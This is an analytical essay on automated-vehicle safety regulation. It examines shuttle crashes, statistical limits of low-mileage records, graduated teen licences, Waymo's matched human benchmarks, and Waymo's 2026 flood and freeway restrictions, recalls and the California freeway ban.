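The committee blamed several people's decisions. Toyota had asked for a traffic signal at the junction, but the plan changed to human guides after talks with the Games' organisers. The security company had trained the guides to hold back pedestrians, although pedestrians had priority and the guides should have stopped the bus. Afterwards, Toyota put the operator in charge of speed and made the warning sounds louder, and the number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20. BBC's *Tokyo 2020* quotes Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, as saying that autonomous vehicles "are not yet realistic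 for normal roads".

The shuttle that crashed in Whitby, Ontario, in December 2021 was under manual control. The attendant, alone on the out-of-service shuttle, was seriously injured. Police found that manual mode had disabled the hazard systems that protect the shuttle when it drives itself, according to Global News' *Autonomous bus was in manual mode when it crashed in Whitby*. Durham Region Transit (2022) confirmed this but did not give the shuttle's speed. The pilot project ended two months later, as the shuttle's manufacturer, Local Motors, was closing. The agency said that the crash and the closure were unrelated.

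Local Motors' Olli 2.0, which Toronto tested that autumn, could travel at 20 km/h in automated mode but 40 km/h under manual control. If the Whitby shuttle had similar settings, its low speed limit applied only while the software was driving. A regulator who allows lighter oversight because of a speed cap should check whether the cap applies in every mode.

### Missed objects and software faults

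Eiheiji's carts run at Level 4, with no driver. In October 2023 one of them hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h (2.5 mph), then detected the contact and made an emergency stop. None of its four passengers was hurt. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, although another sensor had detected it. According to Arab News Japan, service resumed in March 2024 after the town improved the carts' visual recognition.

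The route is a path for cyclists and pedestrians on a former railway line, so bicycles are among the most obvious things to expect on it. Restricting a system to a simple place helps only if developers test it thoroughly on what it will encounter there.

A more serious failure occurred in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, in August 2025. A bus was driving itself at about 20 km/h with a driver on board when it swerved left and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. Three of the 15 people on board had minor injuries. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Collision of an Automated Bus in Hachioji* (2025) traces the swerve to a design fault in which the software read a target position that was 22 seconds old and tried to steer back to it.

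The bus had a limiter to prevent skids and rollovers. It blocked sudden steering at about 30 km/h but allowed more than a full turn of the steering wheel at 20 km/h. The engineers had treated low speed as a reason to omit a safeguard, and tiered rules rest on similar reasoning. The bus also had no independent collision-avoidance system. The planned remedies were to add one, time-stamp the data and cap steering commands.

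An automated bus can hit a fixed object even on a familiar route. In May 2026 an empty bus operating at Level 2 automation scraped a kerb at the main station in Komatsu, Japan. The city withdrew the bus and re-enacted the incident, first at the depot and then at the station, according to Komatsu City's *Findings on the Automated Bus's Contact with a Kerb* (2026).

### Would a narrower route have helped?

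| Incident | Shuttle's speed | In control | Main cause | Would a narrower route have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Stopped | Software, with attendant | Another driver reversed into it | Yes, if it excluded trucks |
| Columbus, 2020 | 7.1 mph | Software, with operator | Hard braking after a steering deviation | No |
| Tokyo, 2021 | About 1 mph | Software and operator | Late slowing and poor traffic control | Yes, if it kept pedestrians apart |
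| Whitby, 2021 | Not stated | Attendant | Manual driving without the hazard systems | Probably not |
| Eiheiji, 2023 | 2.5 mph | Software | Camera missed a bicycle | Only if it excluded bicycles |
| Hachioji, 2025 | 12 mph, then 6 at impact | Software, with driver | Old position data | No |

A shorter or simpler loop would have done little to prevent any of these failures. Preventing the Las Vegas and Tokyo collisions would have required separating the shuttles from other road users, with a dedicated lane or a signal that holds vehicles while people cross. Separation works, but it is expensive, and much of a shuttle's appeal is that it can use ordinary streets. The other failures came from the vehicle or the person driving it, and most could have happened on any route.

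The low speeds seem to have limited the harm. The only serious injury was in Whitby, where the automated system's limits did not apply. But six incidents are a small sample, and I expect luck played some part. If the Hachioji bus had swerved into a pedestrian, the injuries could have been much worse.

### How few miles there are

Services this small can't produce a useful crash rate per mile. The Las Vegas pilot ran for 1,515 hours. At its top permitted speed of 16 mph, the shuttle would have covered about 24,000 miles, but it usually travelled well below that speed, so the real distance was shorter. One collision in 24,000 miles is about 40 per million miles, but that rate is based on a single scrape that another driver caused.

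The Whitby shuttle covered 2,390 km, or about 1,500 miles, including manual driving and setup. It had one crash, a rate of roughly 670 crashes per million miles, but that rate is almost no evidence of how the automation performed.

A clean record over a short distance is no more informative. SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme, reports that a rural service in Kamikoani had run safely for more than 6,000 km, or about 3,700 miles. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

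$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/*n*, the highest crash rate consistent with a crash-free record at 95% confidence. For Kamikoani that is about 800 crashes per million miles, higher than Whitby's figure. Showing that a service crashes less than once per 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles without a crash.

### Licensing by route in Japan

With so little mileage to judge by, a regulator has to examine the vehicle and its route directly. Japan did this for Eiheiji, its first Level 4 service, which needed three approvals in 2023, listed in the transport ministry's *Start of Japan's First Level 4 Service Without a Driver* (2023). The ministry's regional bureau approved the vehicle in March. In early May, a local office registered the operator to carry paying passengers, and the prefecture's public safety commission then permitted driving at Level 4.

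The vehicle approval was for a converted golf-cart-style vehicle from Yamaha that follows its wire at 12 km/h along about 2 km of path, according to the ministry's *Approval of Japan's First Automated Vehicle Needing No Driver* (2023). An earlier approval, for Level 3 operation, had more detailed conditions, set out in the ministry's *Approval of the Eiheiji Last-Mile Automated Vehicle*. Those conditions ruled out operation at night, in thick fog, on icy surfaces, with emergency vehicles on the path, or in rain or snow heavy enough to stop the cart detecting pedestrians.

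A cart at 12 km/h still needed all three approvals. The short route made a thorough review manageable, but the review was still required. Nevada licensed the Las Vegas shuttle much faster, five days after Keolis applied, on a form in which the company itself affirmed that the vehicle was safe. Most of the federal control came through NHTSA's import approval, which required Keolis to report crashes and near misses within 24 hours.

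Licensing by route has weaknesses too. Reviewers who assess each street separately may miss a fault like the one in Hachioji, which can affect every bus with the same software. The Hachioji bus was a model that had already received Level 4 approval. The human role can also remain vague. After the Eiheiji collision, researchers at IATSS, a Japanese traffic-safety association, questioned whether the remote monitor's powers and duties were clear.

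Accident investigation is another gap. In *Proposed Arrangements for Investigating Automated-Vehicle Accidents*, Japan's transport ministry considers having the Japan Transport Safety Board investigate these accidents. It suggests selecting cases by severity, such as death or serious injury, and by automation level, such as Level 4 and above. If a case had to meet both criteria, the board would have investigated none of the Japanese incidents described here, including the Hachioji crash, which exposed a basic design fault.

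Japanese cities are now planning faster services on busier roads. Fukui City's *Fukui Automated Driving Introduction Project* describes a 6.1 km city loop for a bus that can drive itself at up to 40 km/h, with Level 4 service planned for fiscal 2027. At that speed a vehicle has about 11 times the kinetic energy it has at the Eiheiji cart's 12 km/h. The city scheduled a trial of five trips a day for four weeks in autumn 2026, a total of about 850 km. Reaching 300,000 miles would take more than 500 such trials, all without a crash.

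## Limits on place and time: new drivers and robotaxis

Teenage drivers and Waymo's robotaxis, unlike automated shuttles, have driven enough miles to show whether limits on place and time prevent crashes. Many governments restrict when new drivers may drive and whom they may carry, and Waymo's cars work only within mapped areas of certain cities.

### Graduated licences

A graduated licence lets a new driver take on harder conditions in stages. A learner drives with an adult, then alone but not late at night or with a group of young passengers, and finally without those limits. The middle stage keeps beginners out of conditions in which they crash more often, and also reduces how much they drive.

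A Cochrane review of studies on such schemes found that crash rates among 16-year-old drivers fell after places adopted them. Most of the studies compared the years before and after a change in the law, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. Masten, Foss and Marshall, writing in JAMA, compared fatal crashes across US states that adopted schemes of different strength at different times. Under the strongest schemes, which limited both night driving and passengers, fatal crashes fell among 16-year-old drivers but rose among 18-year-olds. The researchers found no clear change for teenage drivers as a whole.

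The rise at 18 could mean that the limits postpone learning. A driver who has rarely driven at night or with friends in the car starts doing both at once when the restrictions end. The rise could also come from teenagers who delay getting a licence. In many states the stages apply only to people under 18, so some teenagers may wait until then and start driving alone with no restrictions and little practice. A third possibility is that something unrelated to licensing affected 18-year-olds in the same states.

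These explanations call for different policies. If drivers lack practice, they need supervised driving in the dark before the limit ends. If the problem is late starters, states should apply the stages to new drivers of all ages. Counts of fatal crashes by age can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include when each driver got a licence or how far they had driven.

Masten and colleagues also counted crashes per head of population, whereas Waymo reports crashes per mile. The per-head rate falls if the scheme keeps teenagers at home. That is a reasonable way to count lives saved, but it doesn't show that a limit makes each mile safer.

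### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Almost a fifth of those miles came in the previous three months. The comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways, and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

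| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

(The counts and intervals are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, treating the human crash rate as exact.)

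The figure for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more such crashes would double Waymo's rate, though the reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful one.

The reductions also differ by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

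Software can do less about the driver behind, which helps explain that last figure. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, researchers at the insurer-funded institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reviews reports of 736 crashes that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Waymo had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Its injury crash rate was 81% below that of human drivers, nearly the same reduction as in Waymo's own comparison.

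For all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. Some California police agencies record few or none of the crashes that cause only property damage, which lowers the apparent human rate and makes Waymo look worse. But Los Angeles is also in California, so this explains the difference only if police practice differs between the two cities.

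### Matching human drivers to the same streets

A citywide average would be the wrong benchmark for a robotaxi, because robotaxis go where customers are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, set out the method that Waymo now uses to correct for this. All five authors worked at Waymo. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the number of miles that Waymo drove there:

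$$B = \frac{\sum_s m_s h_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

Here *h* is the human crash rate in cell *s*, *m* is Waymo's mileage in that cell, and *B* is the crash rate human drivers would have if they spread their driving across the cells as Waymo does.

Suppose human drivers in a city crash 2 times per million miles in a quiet district and 10 times in a busy one. They do three-quarters of their driving in the quiet district, so the city's average is 4. A robotaxi service does three-quarters of its driving in the busy district, so its matched benchmark, the human crash rate for the same mix of driving, is 8. If its cars crash 4 times per million miles, they match the city's average but crash half as often as people would with that mix.

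In San Francisco, the correction raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because Waymo's driving was concentrated in areas where people crash more. The increase was 14% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and 21% in Los Angeles County. For serious injuries in Los Angeles, the correction made almost no difference.

The matching is still fairly coarse. One cell can contain both a busy avenue and a quiet side street, and the federal mileage data leave out many local roads. Waymo's published comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. This probably makes Waymo look slightly worse, because its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and human crash rates are generally higher then. In San Francisco, adjusting for the hour alone raised the human rate of injury crashes by 5%.

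### Criticism of the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote the main benchmark papers, and the company chose which outcomes to measure and supplies the mileage. Waymo responds that peer-reviewed journals published the methods, that anyone can download the data, and that its crash counts come from reports NHTSA requires and can investigate. The IIHS study is a useful check but not a completely independent one, because it relied on Waymo's mileage and two of its authors, Teoh and Kidd, had already worked with Waymo staff on *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind. Still, a mileage error would cancel the 82% reduction in injury crashes only if Waymo's cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

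Waymo also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, since reporting may differ from city to city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, shows an 82% reduction.

Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat. Streetsblog USA calls the human bar far too low, and the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that the comparison is meant to measure the effect of replacing current driving, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even if such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent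 car models, which have better safety equipment. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

Some of the benefit comes from the fact that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and often travels empty between customers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction. That seems a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

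The largest gap in the evidence is other companies' mileage. The IIHS researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company because companies must report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, so it can include every operator that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do. A rule that excused companies from reporting because they stayed inside a geofence would remove the evidence needed to judge whether the exemption was safe.

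### Separating the driver from the streets

Because the human benchmark comes from the same areas, Waymo's comparison measures the driver and removes most of the effect of the area. The crash rate per mile is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{Waymo's rate} = \text{human rate in the same areas} \times \text{Waymo's risk relative to a human}$$

For injury crashes in Phoenix, this is 1.95 × 0.29 = 0.56 per million miles. A geofence can lower the first number by keeping the cars on safer streets. Waymo's published reductions describe only the second, which reflects the driving system's performance, so they don't show that geofences work.

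The two numbers aren't fully independent. A company that stays in one area can map it carefully and test its software on the local junctions, which should improve its driving there. The published data can't show how large this benefit is, because Waymo doesn't send driverless cars to unmapped cities for comparison. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism, that the whole record comes from urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance.

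The effect of the area appears in how much the human benchmark itself varies. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |

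The choice of city can affect crash rates as much as the quality of the driver. Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Differences in reporting may account for some of this gap, since San Francisco's rate of crashes that deploy an airbag is only about 1.5 times Phoenix's. The gap between cities can be even larger for fatal crashes. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo's research found drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

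But Waymo's own crash rate hardly follows the human one. Its injury crash rate in San Francisco is only about 1.2 times its rate in Phoenix, and its highest rate is in Los Angeles, where human drivers have a comparatively low rate. Human crash rates are apparently a weak guide to where this software is likely to crash, so a regulator who used them to pick safe places for robotaxis would gain less than the differences in those rates suggest.

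### What a smaller map or a curfew would achieve

Waymo's early service areas show how a geofence changed the first number. In Arizona, its first fleet of Chrysler minivans drove only in the suburb of Chandler. Chen and colleagues calculated a human benchmark for that fleet about 11% lower than for the later fleet, which also served downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale. In San Francisco, Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in and around the Sunset, a southwestern district with relatively few crashes, and its matched benchmark was below the city's average. By June 2024, after the service had spread to the busy northeast, the benchmark for all its miles was 38% above the average. The early San Francisco benchmark was therefore at least 28% lower than the later one, because Waymo first drove on streets where people crash less often.

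Those reductions are useful but much smaller than the difference between Waymo's software and a human driver. They also disappeared as the company grew, because the quieter districts had fewer customers.

Crash rates also vary by hour. Chen and colleagues compared crashes by human drivers with traffic in San Francisco in 2016. Each rate in the table is relative to the average for the whole day.

| Time | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo's miles | Police-reported crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes |
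| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–6 a.m. | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.31 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| 6–9 a.m. | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 9 a.m.–3:30 p.m. | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 3:30–6:30 p.m. | 20.4% | 29.2% | 0.99 | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| 6:30 p.m.–3 a.m. | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.52 |

A mile driven between 3 and 6 a.m. was 3.6 times as likely to involve an airbag crash as one driven between 6 and 9 a.m. Fatal crashes did not follow this pattern, but there were few of them.

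These figures give a rough estimate of a curfew's effect. If nobody moved their trips to the daytime, a ban on driving from 6:30 p.m. to 6 a.m. would have removed 27% of the miles driven by humans and about 34% of police-reported crashes. The crash rate on the remaining miles would have fallen by only about 9%, though the rate would have fallen by about 16% for serious-injury crashes and about 21% for airbag crashes. So a curfew prevents many crashes by preventing driving, which may also be true of the night limits on teenagers.

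The calculation applies to human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash risk is highest on weekend nights. Alcohol and tiredness probably explain much of the difference. Neither affects software, although darkness can hamper a robotaxi's cameras.

Road type can also distort a comparison. One carmaker's more automated vehicles appeared to crash 43% less often than its less automated ones, but the difference shrank to 10% after an adjustment for how much each group drove on freeways. Waymo has prepared for this problem with *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), which calculates separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets. The paper also warns that performance in minor crashes may not predict performance in severe ones.

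### Whether a record carries over to a new area

Waymo's results in Atlanta, the area where it has driven the least, are encouraging. Over 8.6 million miles there, its injury crash rate is 87% below the human rate, similar to its results elsewhere. It has had no serious-injury crashes, but this is weak evidence. At the local human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none.

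Serious crashes are so rare that a robotaxi service needs a long time in a new city to confirm its safety record from elsewhere. By the rule used earlier for shuttles, about half a million miles without an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, that a service in Atlanta has a lower injury rate than human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash in Atlanta, and about 30 million in Phoenix, where human drivers have fewer serious crashes. For most of the time it takes to drive that far, regulators have to rely on evidence from other cities.

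Insurers face the same problem when they set a price for a city with no history. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tested how well Waymo's record in three cities predicts its record in a fourth. The data covered 648 crashes, many of them trivial, over an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026. The simplest forecast, which assumes one crash rate for all cities, did badly. The other three cities' combined rate implies about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134, and about 38 in Austin, where there were 74. Models that allowed each city to differ did much better, largely because they predicted wider ranges.

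Part of that failure probably comes from the mileage estimates. Jang divided Waymo's miles among the cities according to their shares of all driving up to the end of 2025, but Waymo's newer services were growing faster than the one in Phoenix. Comparing those totals with Waymo's figures for March 2026 suggests that in early 2026 Austin accounted for about 11% of new miles in the four cities, not 6%, and Phoenix for about 27%, not 40%. If that division held for the whole period, applying the other cities' crash rate would give about 74 crashes in Austin, almost exactly the real number, and about 189 in Phoenix, which is too high.

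Jang also tried to predict a new city's crash rate from its resemblance to known cities in road layout, population and past human crashes. Many expansion decisions rest on the same intuition, for example that Austin looks more like Phoenix than San Francisco. In the test, using resemblance did not consistently improve predictions over treating all cities as equally similar. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting an advantage reliably would take data from about twelve cities. The model's forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver had midpoints of 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, well below the rate in every city in its training data, so they are a poor guide to crash rates there.

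The software changes as well as the city. Waymo's headline figures combine many software versions, and Jang points out that each release is in effect a new driver with its own risk. Waymo says it combines them because smaller samples would give less certain results, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that, as the service spreads to 15 US cities, the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

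Evidence seems to transfer least well when the type of road changes. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, even though freeways should be simpler to drive on than downtown streets. The cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles, but mostly on surface streets, which had not shown that they could handle a closed freeway lane.

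## Waymo's flood and freeway restrictions in 2026

In the year before California's freeway ban, Waymo had already narrowed its own operating domain several times, first because of floods and then because of construction zones. Both hazards are temporary and the affected roads stay on the map, so a limit that excludes these hazards needs current information about where they are.

### The San Antonio flood

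On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in. The flood swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

In a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The defect was therefore in the cars' response to the water rather than in their sensors. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes this to the lack of any rule that made the car stop for water in its path.

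Waymo responded the same day by changing what it calls the approved scope of operation, in effect its ODD, for all 3,791 affected vehicles. The new scope excluded more of the conditions in which a car was likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo enforced it with weather-related controls and map changes, neither of which changed what a car would do if it reached a flooded road.

Four days later Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall. A software recall doesn't require anyone to bring a car to a garage, and Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it had no other owners to notify. A manufacturer of privately owned cars could not have restricted all of them within a day.

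In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA called the restriction an interim remedy. The agency required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

### Why the boundary failed in Atlanta

On 20 May, during severe storms, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta and got stuck. The Next Web describes the interim remedy as a patch less than two weeks old, but NHTSA's letter says that all affected vehicles had it by 20 April, so the restriction had been in force for a month.

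Waymo monitors alerts from the National Weather Service to guide its plans for floods. For an alert to keep a car out of the water, several things have to happen in order:

1. Rain falls, and water starts to collect on the road.
2. Forecasters recognise the danger and issue an alert.
3. Waymo receives the alert and decides where its cars may not go.
4. Cars in the area receive the new limit and avoid the road or stop somewhere safe.

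In Atlanta, the street flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo had no alert to act on, so the car was still officially within its permitted domain, even though the restriction was meant to keep cars out of floods.

The cost of a late signal is easy to estimate. Suppose a road becomes impassable at time *t*<sub>w</sub>, the alert comes at *t*<sub>a</sub>, Waymo needs a further time *d* to clear its cars from the area, and *c* of its cars use the road each hour. The expected number of cars that reach the water is

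$$N = c \times \max(0,\; t_a + d - t_w)$$

If four cars an hour drive toward a flooded road, the alert comes 20 minutes after the flood starts, and Waymo takes another 10 minutes to clear the area, two cars reach the water. Halving Waymo's delay to 5 minutes lowers this only to about 1.7. An alert 10 minutes before the flood would lower it to zero. In this example, most of the risk depends on when the forecaster issues the alert, which neither Waymo nor its regulator controls.

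Waymo's interim remedy could reduce how often its cars encountered floods, but not how dangerous those encounters were. When an alert came late or not at all, the car had to rely on software that did not reliably stop it at the water's edge. Waymo did not yet have a final fix for that software.

The map changes had a different weakness. A map needs no forecast to exclude a low-lying road that floods every year, but somebody has to have thought to list that road. Waymo's restriction was also aimed at higher-speed roads, so the map changes would not have covered the Midtown street if it did not count as one.

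After the Atlanta failure, Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been closed since late April. Closing a whole city when storms threaten depends less on timing than waiting for a flood warning, because a thunderstorm forecast usually comes well before the warning. It also cancels many trips that would have been safe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

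Smith also said that Waymo needed data on such situations, probably from a lot of supervised or manual driving. Restrictions that keep cars away from floods also prevent them from collecting that data, much as a ban on night driving can leave a teenager without practice driving in the dark.

### Closed freeway lanes

Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly entered lanes that road crews had closed. The table combines Waymo's June recall, as amended in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with the counts in its November recall, which Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

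| Date (2026) | Events | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving from 19 May, then recalled the software |
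| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway rides nationwide and issued another recall |

The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents had different causes. Crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, so an accurate list could have kept the cars away from the ramps. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A passenger wrote online that the car had sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. A better list of closures would do little to prevent this kind of error, in which a car drives between cones directly in front of it.

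Waymo's second freeway restriction lasted just over five weeks. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The update improved how the cars recognised construction zones and responded to emergency vehicles in them. It also gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed a car when it might be inside one. Waymo added better warning of planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

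The remedy seemed to work for a while. The November recall covers eight incidents within 37 days, starting on 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were none earlier, a regulator judging the fix at the end of September would have seen a clean record. But without knowing how many closures the cars had encountered, the regulator would have struggled to tell whether the fix was working.

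On 6 November Waymo released an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes.

These were probably the three cars that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates that incident to 5 November. But KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the recall's date of 9 November. The date matters because the cars already had the new software on 9 November.

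The other incident behind California's ban involved a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. A Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the patrol vehicles and drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. Potter dates the incident to 6 November, but Rivers places it a day after the construction-zone incident, which would be 10 November if the recall's date for that incident is right. A traffic break moves along the road and ends within minutes, so no map could mark it in advance.

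California's ban took effect on 11 November. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets too, and on 19 November it filed two recalls. One covered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other covered intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

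Rivers says each November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report of 3,871, the number in the June recall.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It also said the closed-lane events behind the November recall had caused no collisions or injuries. That is reassuring, but eleven events are too few to show that such driving is safe. If each event had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in eleven events. A collision could also be far worse than on a city street, because freeway speeds are higher and construction workers are on foot.

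### Restricting a permit without revoking it

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. It let Waymo keep its permits but added a freeway ban to the ones for carrying the public and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could still serve surface streets and, with a trained specialist in the car, test on freeways.

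California's DMV adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April. The rules let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather when public safety requires it, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, and the DMV can demand further information about traffic violations or risky behaviour, according to Inside Global Tech. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may "restrict, suspend, or revoke" its permit, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026).

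A targeted restriction has advantages over a suspension like the one the DMV imposed on Cruise in 2023. Suspending Waymo's whole permit would have removed its cars from surface streets, where they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Some passengers would have gone back to human drivers, and injuries could have risen. A regulator whose only sanction is a full suspension may also hesitate to use it when the evidence concerns one kind of road.

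Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to show that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that Waymo must prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timeline. The burden of proof has shifted from the DMV, which had to identify a hazard before imposing the ban, to Waymo, which now has to show that the hazard is gone.

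The number of closures Waymo's cars have encountered would be more informative than a period without incidents. By the rule used earlier for crash-free miles, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an error to show that its cars fail less than once in 1,000 closures. Testing with specialists aboard can provide some of these closures, as long as Waymo also counts the times the specialist had to take over.

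The California DMV has no authority outside the state. Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it stopped those rides voluntarily. The California order became public on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

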